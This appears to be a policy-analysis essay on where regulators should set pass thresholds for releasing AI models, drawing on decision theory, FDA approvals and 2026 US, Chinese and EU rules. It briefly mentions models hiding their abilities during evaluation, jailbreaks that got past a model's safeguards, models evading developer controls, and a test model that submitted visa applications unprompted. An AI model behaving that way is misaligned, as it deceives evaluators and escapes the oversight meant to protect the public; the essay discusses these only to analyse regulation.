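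Private rehearsals also hide the number of attempts. A developer could train and test 20 versions, then submit only the one that scored best. The authority would see a pass on the first attempt and might give it far too much weight. The authority could require developers to record and disclose every internal run of a test like the official one, but it would need some way to find the runs they left out.

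## Can the authority do better than one pass-or-fail line?

An authority can do better than a single line if it treats applicants with unclear results differently from those with clear ones. It can test them again or grant them a licence that it can later withdraw. Both options have drawbacks, and a licence that the authority can withdraw on paper may be hard to withdraw in practice.

### Two lines instead of one

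Suppose the lorry authority can send any driver to an examiner for a road test after the simulator. The road test gives the right result for 90% of acceptable drivers and 90% of unacceptable ones, and its errors have nothing to do with the simulator's. Each road test does harm d, which covers the examiner's time and the delay, measured in false refusals. If p is the probability, given the simulator score, that a driver is unacceptable, the expected harms are:

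| Decision | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| License now | Lp |
| Refuse now | 1 − p |
| Send to a road test and follow the result | d + 0.1Lp + 0.1(1 − p) |

Comparing the last row with the other two gives two lines:

$$\text{license now if } p\le\frac{d+0.1}{0.9L+0.1},\qquad \text{refuse now if } p\ge\frac{0.9-d}{0.9+0.1L}$$

With L = 10 and d = 0.05, the authority should license a driver immediately if p is at most 1.6%, refuse immediately if p is at least 45%, and order a road test in between. A slower or more expensive road test narrows this middle band. At d = 0.3, the band runs from 4.4% to 32%, and when d is above about 0.73, the band disappears, leaving the single line at 9%.

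The base rate determines which simulator scores fall in the band. With the usual separation of 2 and d = 0.05, the lines are:

| Base rate | Refuse below | License at or above | Drivers sent to a road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 47 | 11% |
| 10% | 40 | 59 | 46% |
| 20% | 44 | 64 | 53% |
| 50% | 51 | 70 | 40% |
| 80% | 58 | 77 | 14% |

The band is always about 19 points wide, but the share of drivers in it varies greatly with the base rate. The share is small when nearly all applicants are acceptable or nearly all are unacceptable, because most scores then leave little doubt. It grows as the base rate nears the range where, for many drivers' scores, licensing and refusing are almost equally good choices.

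At a base rate of 10%, the two-line rule makes about 7 false approvals and 62 false refusals per 1,000 applicants, compared with 15 and 155 for the best single line. Total harm, including the cost of the road tests, falls from 301 to about 158. It would be about 240 if the authority ignored the simulator and gave everyone a road test.

Some tests of AI systems already have a middle verdict. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks for AI systems that advise doctors, with verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive based on 95% confidence intervals. In a trial on data from a national health survey of 4,096 people, some verdicts were inconclusive. A confidence interval shows how uncertain a measurement is, but the conventional 95% level does not depend on L or the harm from delay. An authority that used such verdicts would still have to decide whether to delay licensing a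 system whose verdict was inconclusive.

### Dividing medical devices between an algorithm and a committee

The FDA clears most medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, gathered data on over 31,000 devices cleared this way, about 10% of which were later recalled. They trained an algorithm to predict recalls from what the FDA knew when the maker applied. Recent recalls of the older devices the maker cited for comparison were among the best predictors.

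The algorithm gives a higher risk to a recalled device than to an unrecalled one about 77% of the time. If the scores for each group followed a bell curve, the separation would be about 1, half that of the lorry simulator. Zhalechian and colleagues therefore use the algorithm to decide only the clearer cases. In their main example, it accepts devices with a predicted recall risk below 0.16, rejects those above 0.46 and leaves the rest to the FDA's committees. They set these thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, not by weighing the consequences of delay. They also limited the committees' workload and required minimum rates for rejecting unsafe devices and accepting safe ones.

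On devices the researchers had set aside for testing, the policy would have cut the committees' workload by 43.0%. It would also have rejected 38.9% of the devices that later had a recall, which is the paper's estimated improvement in the recall rate. This assumes that the committees would decide the remaining cases as they do now.

The policy that achieves this improvement also rejects safe devices. Zhalechian and colleagues describe 13.7% of the rejected devices as safe, but this figure is consistent with the workload result only if it means that the policy rejects 13.7% of all safe devices. Since safe devices are far more common, the policy would then reject at least three of them for every unsafe one. Those rejections are worthwhile only if clearing an unsafe device does at least three times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. The ratio is worse at stricter settings. Raising the share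 of unsafe devices rejected from 50.1% to 72.2% would mean rejecting roughly nine more safe devices for each additional unsafe one.

The paper also estimates savings of $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year. This estimate includes the cost of replacing recalled devices but not what patients lose when the algorithm rejects a safe device. A recall is an imperfect sign that the FDA should have refused a device, since many recalls concern temporary or minor problems. And the algorithm was trained only on devices that the FDA had cleared, so it has no data on how refused devices would have performed, just as an authority that follows up only licensed drivers has no data on how refused applicants would have driven.

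The FDA could avoid most of these problems by letting the algorithm accept devices but not reject them. The committees' workload would then fall by about 27% instead of 43%, and no maker would lose a clearance without a human review. The effect on recalls would depend on how well the committees used the algorithm's warnings.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

An authority can also apply two lines after every single trial. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this during the Second World War. The tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the results so far, stops and approves if the product reaches an upper limit, stops and refuses if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise runs another trial. If α is the false-approval rate the authority will accept and β the false-refusal rate, the limits are approximately:

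$$\text{approve at }\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad\text{refuse at }\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

In the earlier example, an unacceptable AI model does harm in 1 trial out of 100 and an acceptable one in 1 out of 200. Each clean trial multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.005, and each harmful output halves it. If the authority approves at a ratio of 100 and refuses at 1/20, it keeps false approvals to about 1% and false refusals below 5%. With these thresholds, it licenses a model with no harmful outputs after 915 trials. Each harmful output adds about 138 clean trials to that requirement, and five in the first 90 trials lead to a refusal.

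With the sequential rule, the authority would need an average of roughly 2,800 trials to decide on an acceptable model and 1,700 on an unacceptable one. A fixed-length test with similar error rates would need about 5,000 for every model. The sequential rule would also reject far fewer acceptable models than a rule requiring 915 clean trials in a row. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average, if the trials are independent and there are only two kinds of applicant.

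An authority that knows the base rate of acceptable applicants can start from the prior odds and set its limits on the odds that the applicant is acceptable. An applicant from a pool with a high base rate starts closer to the limit for granting a licence and usually needs less testing.

The likelihood ratio includes every result, good or bad, so stopping early does not turn the test into a series of retakes. An authority that instead checked an ordinary pass threshold after each trial and stopped at the first pass would make far more false approvals than it intended. Sequential testing doesn't remove bias, so testers who are poor at elicitation will reach the wrong decision sooner.

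### When a second test helps more than a stricter threshold

Suppose the lorry authority wants no more than 1% of unacceptable drivers to pass. With one simulator score, it has to refuse 63% of acceptable drivers. If each driver takes a second, equally good test and the authority averages the scores, it has to refuse only 31%, provided the errors are independent. The benefit shrinks quickly if the tests tend to make the same mistakes:

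| Correlation between the errors | Separation of the average score | Acceptable drivers refused at a 1% false-approval rate | Total harm at the best threshold (L = 10, base rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 31% | 149 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 51% | 235 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 61% | 289 |
| 1 (same as a single test) | 2.00 | 63% | 301 |

The last column leaves out the cost of the second test. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test reduces harm by about 152 units per 1,000 drivers, so it is worth giving if its cost per driver is less than 0.15 of the harm from one false refusal. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only about 12 units, and the authority would probably do better to keep one test and adjust the threshold.

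Adding more tests of the same kind cannot make up for a high correlation. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of them gives a separation of 2.83, the same as averaging two independent tests. A weak test of a different kind can therefore be more useful than repeating a good one. An independent test with a separation of only 1 adds more than a second simulator score whose errors correlate above 0.6 with those of the first.

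The authority should also choose carefully how to combine test scores. Requiring at least 50.5 on each of two independent tests would approve about 2% of unacceptable drivers and refuse 31% of acceptable ones. Averaging the scores could keep the same false-approval rate while refusing only 21% of acceptable drivers, because an excellent score on one test could make up for a near miss on the other.

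The correlation between two evaluations' errors is difficult to measure without AI models whose true status is known, so the authority should look for reasons to expect the evaluations to make different mistakes. For instance, a laboratory test of how much a model helps a novice would not depend on the same prompts or scoring as an automated question set, although both could fail if the developer supplied a model that hid its abilities.

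### Licences that the authority can withdraw

A false approval does less harm if the authority can discover and reverse it. Let r be the probability that the authority notices the mistake and can stop the harm, and let t be the share of the total harm that has already happened by then. The expected harm of a false approval, and so the effective cost ratio, is:

$$L_{\text{eff}}=L\,[1-r(1-t)]$$

The authority can use this figure in place of L in the threshold formula. For the lorry simulator with L = 10 and a base rate of 10%, the results are:

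| Type of harm | r | t | Effective cost ratio | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and visible | 90% | 10% | 1.9 | 42.2 |
| Hidden | 20% | 10% | 8.2 | 49.5 |
| Fast | 90% | 90% | 9.1 | 50.1 |
| The authority cannot stop it | 0% | – | 10 | 50.5 |

A revocable licence justifies a much lower threshold for slow, visible harm, but hardly any change if the harm is hidden or happens before the authority can act. (The formula leaves out the harm of withdrawing a good licence by mistake, so it slightly favours the lower threshold.)

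The bottom row describes an AI developer that publishes its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can copy published weights, run them privately and train the model to ignore its safeguards. The authority could ban further distribution, but it could not recall the copies. It should therefore use the full cost ratio when a developer wants to publish weights, even if a lower ratio would be right for the same model run on the developer's own servers.

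*Regulation with Experimentation* analyses how to combine testing before approval with learning afterwards, with the authority withdrawing approval if enough bad news builds up. The value of learning from use depends on whether there is another way to learn. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, contrast two economic models that differ on this point. Gans (2024) assumes that society learns about AI's harms by using it, and finds that faster adoption may be best, especially if it is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that uncertainty about a possible disaster shrinks over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is a reason to wait.

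### How well has accelerated approval worked?

The FDA has issued a kind of revocable licence since 1992. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease after showing that it affects an indirect measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail.

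*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. Twenty-nine became regular approvals, 10 were withdrawn and 7 were still unresolved. Confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for only 20 of the 46, so at least nine approvals became regular without that evidence, often because the drug had improved another indirect measure, such as the time before the cancer grew. Some of these drugs may still help patients, since a trial can miss a real benefit, but the second decision was less demanding than the idea of a provisional licence suggests.

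Withdrawal can also be slow, although the study found that the typical time from approval to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market until 2023, about four years after its confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit. The company had disputed the FDA's proposal to withdraw it.

These delays limit how far the threshold can fall. Suppose useless drugs would otherwise sell for 12 years, and the FDA withdraws half of them after 3.6 years. Then r is 50% and t is 30%, so the effective cost ratio is 65% of L. That justifies a somewhat lower threshold, but the threshold could be much lower if the FDA quickly withdrew almost every useless drug. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which should help the FDA find mistakes sooner.

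### Trying an AI system on a small group first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, a developer chooses how far a new system will go beyond existing ones, and a bigger step makes the system's harms more uncertain. The regulator can allow an immediate release or require a beta test, which is a release to a small group. Based on the test results, the regulator then approves the system for everybody or withdraws it.

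The regulator and the developer disagree because the developer counts only the harm it suffers itself, while the regulator counts harm to everyone. Suppose a society has 1,000 people, including the developer, and each user gains 10 units from the system, net of any harm to themselves. The developer can capture that gain through the price. If each user also does an expected harm of h to every person, the regulator should allow an immediate release only if 1,000h is at most 10, so h can be no more than 0.01. The developer would release the system with h as high as 10. Both would release the system if h were below 0.01 and test it first if h were above 10. Between those values, the developer would release a system that should have a beta test first.

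After the test, the regulator makes the same comparison again, with h updated to reflect the results. Remaining uncertainty counts as expected harm in the model, so the regulator may withdraw a system that seemed fairly harmless in the test if it could still cause too much harm. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this policy to making developers pay for the harm they cause, mainly because developers cannot pay for very large harms and may be more optimistic than the regulator.

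The 2024 revision of the paper finds that the policy makes the right testing and release decisions for any system developers have already built, but can still encourage them to build systems that are too risky. A regulator could prevent this by threatening to refuse every system with the wrong level of risk. But once a developer has paid to build one, testing and perhaps approving it may be better for society, so the threat isn't credible. *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a later version, makes the stronger claim that the two-stage policy achieves the best outcome for society. The 2024 result supports this claim for testing and release, but not for the choice of what to build.

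Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to dangerous AI. First, it assumes that the regulator can fully reverse the initial release, so that a withdrawn system does no further harm. This excludes published weights and any harm that spreads after a system is switched off. Second, the main version of the model assumes that a tiny test group reveals as much as a large one. An appendix considers tests that are less likely to reveal anything when the group is small. If small tests are nearly useless, the developer either tests on a large group or not at all. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses could put a regulator in a similar position, because a group small enough to be safe would probably never encounter it.

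### A regulator judged in hindsight

Approval can also be partial, even when the authority expects no further evidence. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator who knows how good or bad an innovation might be but not how likely each possibility is. The public eventually learns the truth and criticises her for the size of her mistake. She chooses an extent of approval, y, between 0 and 1, which could be the share of districts where self-driving cars may operate. If v₀ is the value of the existing technology, m the highest possible value of the innovation and l the lowest, she minimises her worst possible mistake by choosing:

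$$y^*=\frac{m-v_0}{m-l}$$

The regulator can approve an innovation in only a share of districts, y*, chosen to balance the harm from approving a bad innovation too widely against the benefit lost by approving a good one too narrowly. If the worst innovation would do L = 10 times as much harm as the best would do good, y* is 1/11, so she should open about 9% of districts. Her worst possible loss is then 0.91 times the best innovation's benefit, compared with 1 times if she refuses and 10 times if she approves fully. With L = 100, she would open only about 1% of districts. When a false approval is much worse than a false refusal, partial approval therefore makes her worst loss only slightly smaller than refusal does.

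A delay can serve the same purpose for the regulator, which Malladi suggests may explain some slow decisions at the FDA. Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist, recalled that his team was ready to recommend a new insulin after four months, but his supervisor refused because people would say they had rushed if anything went wrong. Such a delay may protect the agency from criticism while patients go without a good drug. If the regulator could assign probabilities to the possible values and cared only about the average outcome, either full approval or refusal would be at least as good as a partial licence that produced no new information.

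Partial approval is easier to defend if it produces evidence or gives the authority time to collect some. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* proposes allowing limited sales of a new drug while long-term trials continue. The regulator would adjust the limit as results arrived, so some patients would benefit early if the drug was good, and not everyone would be exposed to it if it was bad.

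Malladi also considers applicants who produce costly evidence and can hide their failures. Suppose a car company must show a certain number of error-free trips. A company with a safe car may give up if each trip is expensive, while one with a worse car and cheap trips can keep going until it has enough good ones. The regulator will therefore make both kinds of mistake wherever it sets a single line. It can reduce the worst mistakes by opening more districts to companies that show more successful trips, with no approval for those that show the fewest and full approval for those that show the most.

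This argument depends on harm growing in proportion to the extent of approval. That is plausible for self-driving cars, because a bad car in 9% of districts should cause roughly 9% as many crashes, but much less plausible for an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If 9% of users had access to the model and one of them was a capable terrorist, the harm could be as great as if everyone had access. A limited licence for such a model would have to depend on who the users were and what they could do with it, as well as how many there were.

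## How do existing AI release rules set the line?

China sets a numerical pass mark for AI services. American and European rules leave the line to officials, judges or developers, and rarely state how strong the evidence has to be. None of the published rules uses a base rate. The table compares the main arrangements, including one that was a single emergency order and one that is only a draft bill:

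| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | Main evidence | Who has to make the case | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese national standard | The provider, then the authority that handles its filing | Sampled answers to test questions | The provider | The measured rate decides |
| US executive order | Nobody, on paper | Classified tests of hacking ability | Nobody, on paper | Not public |
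| US order against Claude Fable 5 | The Commerce Department | A reported way around the safeguards | In practice, the developer | The model goes offline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Findings of independent evaluators | The government | The model stays available |
| White House accord | The developer | Internal controls and outside audits | The developer, to its own board | The developer decides |
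| EU code of practice | The developer, then the European Commission | The developer's risk assessment | The developer | The developer adds a safety margin |
| Developers' own rules | The developer | The developer's capability tests | The developer's staff | The developer adds safeguards |

### China's pass mark

The Chinese numbers first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee. The Standardization Administration of China kept them in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images or other content for the public.

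At least 90% of a service's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to violating business ethics. People check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, software such as keyword filters checks the answers to at least 1,000, and the service must reach 90% on both checks. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion and health. Each of these two samples contains at least 300 questions. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing with a service that refuses everything.

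A sample of 1,000 answers still leaves some random error. If the questions come from a much larger bank, the chances of reaching 90% are:

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

One check distinguishes an 89% service from a 91% service about as well as the lorry simulator distinguishes its two kinds of driver, with a separation of 2.1. The last column assumes that people and software judge answers alike. This is doubtful, because a keyword filter will miss a harmful answer that avoids the keywords. If the bank contains only the required minimum of 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 covers half of it, and the chances of passing one check change to about 9% at a true rate of 89% and 95% at a true rate of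 91%.

The standard compares the measured rate with the 90% limit and adds no guard band, which is a margin for random error. A guard band of twice the random error would raise the pass mark from 900 acceptable answers to 919. A service with a true rate of exactly 90% would then pass about 2% of the time instead of 53%.

The four requirements together are stricter than any one of them. Suppose a service gives 91% acceptable answers, refuses 96% of the questions it should refuse, and refuses 4% of those it should answer. It does better than the standard requires on every measure, but if the results are independent and the question banks are large, it has only about a 55% chance of passing all four tests.

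The standard doesn't specify the base rate of unacceptable services (π) or how many times worse a false approval is than a false refusal (L). For a single check, a pass mark halfway between an 89% service and a 91% one is best only if L × π/(1 − π) equals 1. This holds if 10% of services are unacceptable and a false approval is nine times as bad as a false refusal, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

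The single average also treats all 31 risks as equally serious. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each political or discriminatory risk, including the promotion of terrorism. A service that gave unacceptable answers to every question on three of these risks, and to no others, would score about 92.5% and almost certainly pass both content checks. It would probably fail the refusal test, but a service with just one such weakness could easily pass. If 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank concerned that risk and the service answered all of them but refused the rest, it would pass a test of 300 randomly chosen questions about 95% of the time.

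Under the 2024 document, a provider may assess its service itself or hire someone else to do it, and should submit the report when it files the service with the authorities. The provider also writes the test questions. A service whose outputs are acceptable 89% of the time would have about an even chance of passing a single content check within four attempts if the provider kept repeating it with fresh samples. Three responsible managers must sign an in-house report, which gives them a personal reason to avoid such retesting. A provider that misses a requirement can explain what it has done so far and how it plans to comply, so a failed test does not necessarily mean a refusal. The Georgetown University centre that published the English translation of the 2025 standard considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

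A 90% pass mark may suit everyday content, but it would be far too low for the most serious dangers. If it applied to instructions for making biological weapons, a service could provide them in one answer out of ten and still pass. TC260 tells providers to pay attention to the risk that AI could help create such weapons, deceive people or copy itself, but it sets no pass rate for these dangers.

### A voluntary review in the United States

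On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model.

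The NSA's line is a capability threshold that determines which models the government wants to examine. The order does not set a pass threshold for the review itself. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes other possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

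CBS News (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised the details in August but had not published them. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), they were still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

Governments have a good reason to keep the test tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. That reason is much weaker for the pass threshold. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether better safeguards would be enough to meet it, and one with a dangerous model has no clear reason to hold it back. While the threshold is secret, nobody outside the government can check whether it accounts for errors in the tests, or whether officials apply the same one to every company.

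Some commentators argue that the review is formally voluntary but mandatory in practice. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, made this argument in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June but, at the government's request, offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

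The Center is a liberal think tank and a strong critic of Trump. Its article and the one about open questions are also not independent, because Conner wrote both. But the basic facts support the description. OpenAI wanted to release a model, waited because officials asked it to, and released it widely only after they agreed. This came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had reason to doubt that it could safely refuse. However, one delayed launch does not show that every developer now needs permission, and the government could not easily have enforced its request under an order that disclaims any power to license.

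### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the competitor, Anthropic, to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody.

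The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. The government disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

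A successful attack on a model's safeguards is weak evidence by itself that the model is unacceptable. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, so a jailbreak is almost as likely for an acceptable model as for an unacceptable one. If experts can break 95% of acceptable models and all unacceptable ones, a break multiplies the odds that a model is unacceptable by only 1.05. The evidence would be much stronger if the jailbroken model could do serious harm that other models could not. Anthropic denied this, but it had an obvious interest in doing so. The government may have had classified evidence to the contrary, and outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was a mistake without seeing it.

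Weak evidence can justify an emergency suspension. Suppose each day that an unacceptable model stays online does L times as much harm as each day that an acceptable one is offline. The government should then suspend a model if the probability that it is unacceptable is above 1/(1 + L), which is about 1% when L is 100. A probability of 3% would be enough, but the same standard applies on every later day. If a week of tests gave results five times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one, the probability would fall from 3% to about 0.6%, and the government should let the model back online.

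Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. These conditions might make a future mistake easier to catch, but none required Fable 5 to achieve a particular test result.

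The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government publish its criteria, including what separates a fixable bug from a national emergency. To suspend a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The written finding would probably have made the biggest difference in June, because it would have forced the government to state what it thought Fable 5 could do. The 30-day limit would not have shortened that suspension, which lasted 19 days. If officials had to wait for ongoing harm, they would act too late against a danger that could do most of its damage in a day.

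The article also recommends giving the main evaluation role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that already tests models under agreements with developers. The Commerce Department could then restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* goes further, calling for mandatory vetting before release and a ban on any model that fails. Both recommend more funding for CAISI, whose budget Third Way puts at $15 million.

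### An accord about controls

The administration chose a looser arrangement in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment that relies on companies to regulate themselves, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) says they promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls, set up teams to do this, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams.

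The companies and the government set dates for some of this at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
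| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A company could meet all of these deadlines and still release an unacceptable model, because the deadlines cover whether auditors and controls exist, not what the auditors find. Auditors could still help if they checked evaluations for biases that more testing doesn't remove. But the company that hires the auditor also decides whether to release the model, and its incentives may favour a low threshold.

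In October, the government's new Super Intelligence Task Force asked more of AI companies after release, telling them to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Prompt reports would make it easier to correct a false approval. But a reporting requirement could discourage companies from looking for problems if each report increased the risk of a suspension like Fable 5's. For this reason, the Atlantic Council recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

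### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the fullest account. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

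Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* also reports that a block would need a judge's approval. Under these rules, the Commerce Department would apparently have had to persuade a judge before suspending Fable 5.

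The reported bar specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable. Requiring the government to show that a model is more likely than not to cause such a disaster would be right only if L is 1. If L is 100, meaning that approving an unacceptable model does as much harm as 100 false refusals, a judge should block a model when the probability is above about 1%. Suppose each of 20 models had a 10% chance of being unacceptable. The more-likely-than-not standard would let all of them through, with an expected harm equal to 200 false refusals. Refusing all 20 would cause an expected 18 false refusals.

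A judge could also interpret the bar as requiring proof only that a serious risk exists. A well-supported 2% chance of a thousand deaths might then be enough. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what "imminent" and "foreseeable" mean, and Congress could settle this by stating a probability or a standard of proof.

The cost ratio, L, depends on both the size of the harm and what is lost when the government blocks an acceptable model. If that loss were $100 million, a disaster costing $1 billion would give an L of 10, and a 9% probability would justify a block. If the loss were $5 billion, L would be 0.2 and the probability would have to be above 83%. For a disaster many times larger than the minimum, a small probability would justify a block in both cases.

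Anthropic's own models were suspended four months earlier, so it would benefit from a rule that makes suspensions harder. Its bill would also override certain state laws, but it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and accept independent evaluation. The executive order requires none of these. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer. The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt to deal with the problem, and argues that any power to restrict models should come with mandatory disclosure and court review.

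### Europe's safety margin

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Under the code, the developer defines measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and explains which level of risk is acceptable and why. It applies this standard with a safety margin and releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

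The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but it lists factors for the developer to consider, including weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, improvements in the model's capabilities after testing, and the chance that someone bypasses the safeguards. Considering these factors is better than allowing for random error alone. In the earlier example of an authority with poor elicitation, two standard errors came to only 5 points on a test with 400 tasks. Once the authority allowed for the average bias, the variation in bias between models, the base rate and an L of 100, the best pass threshold was 28 points higher than the original 50.

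A developer can also use the accuracy of past forecasts to choose a starting safety margin. Suppose the highest acceptable rate of some misbehaviour is 10 cases per 100,000 conversations. Allowing for the average error in OpenAI's forecasts, a factor of 1.75, would require a forecast no higher than 5.7. Allowing for the worst error, a factor of 21, would require one below 0.5. OpenAI's forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking, which proved far too low, would have passed with the smaller margin but not with the larger one. A developer that used the larger margin for every kind of misbehaviour might never release anything, so it makes sense to reserve it for the most harmful kinds.

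Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, which would not deter it if it expected to earn $10 billion from an unacceptable model. The power to take the model off the market matters more because it can remove the profit.

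### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Some developers add safeguards when they cannot show that a model is below a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give significant help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It had not established that the model could do this, but it applied the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that could. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent because of biological risks.

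This rule reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's draft bill. Under the bill, a model stays available unless the government can prove a danger, while the company's own rule requires safeguards unless tests can exclude one. The two can be consistent, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than an unnecessary ban. If leaving out safeguards that a model needs is 100 times as bad as adding ones it doesn't need, a developer should add them whenever the chance that they are needed is above about 1%. Few tests are accurate enough to get the probability of a dangerous ability below that level for a highly capable model.

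As models improve, the capability test may therefore stop affecting the decision. If a developer cannot rule out the danger for any new model, every new model gets the stricter safeguards whatever its score, and the release decision depends on how well those safeguards work. The developer would then do better to spend its testing budget attacking the safeguards than measuring the capability again. Because the developer decides what counts as ruling out a danger, the rule also gives it a reason to prefer tests that make its models look safe.

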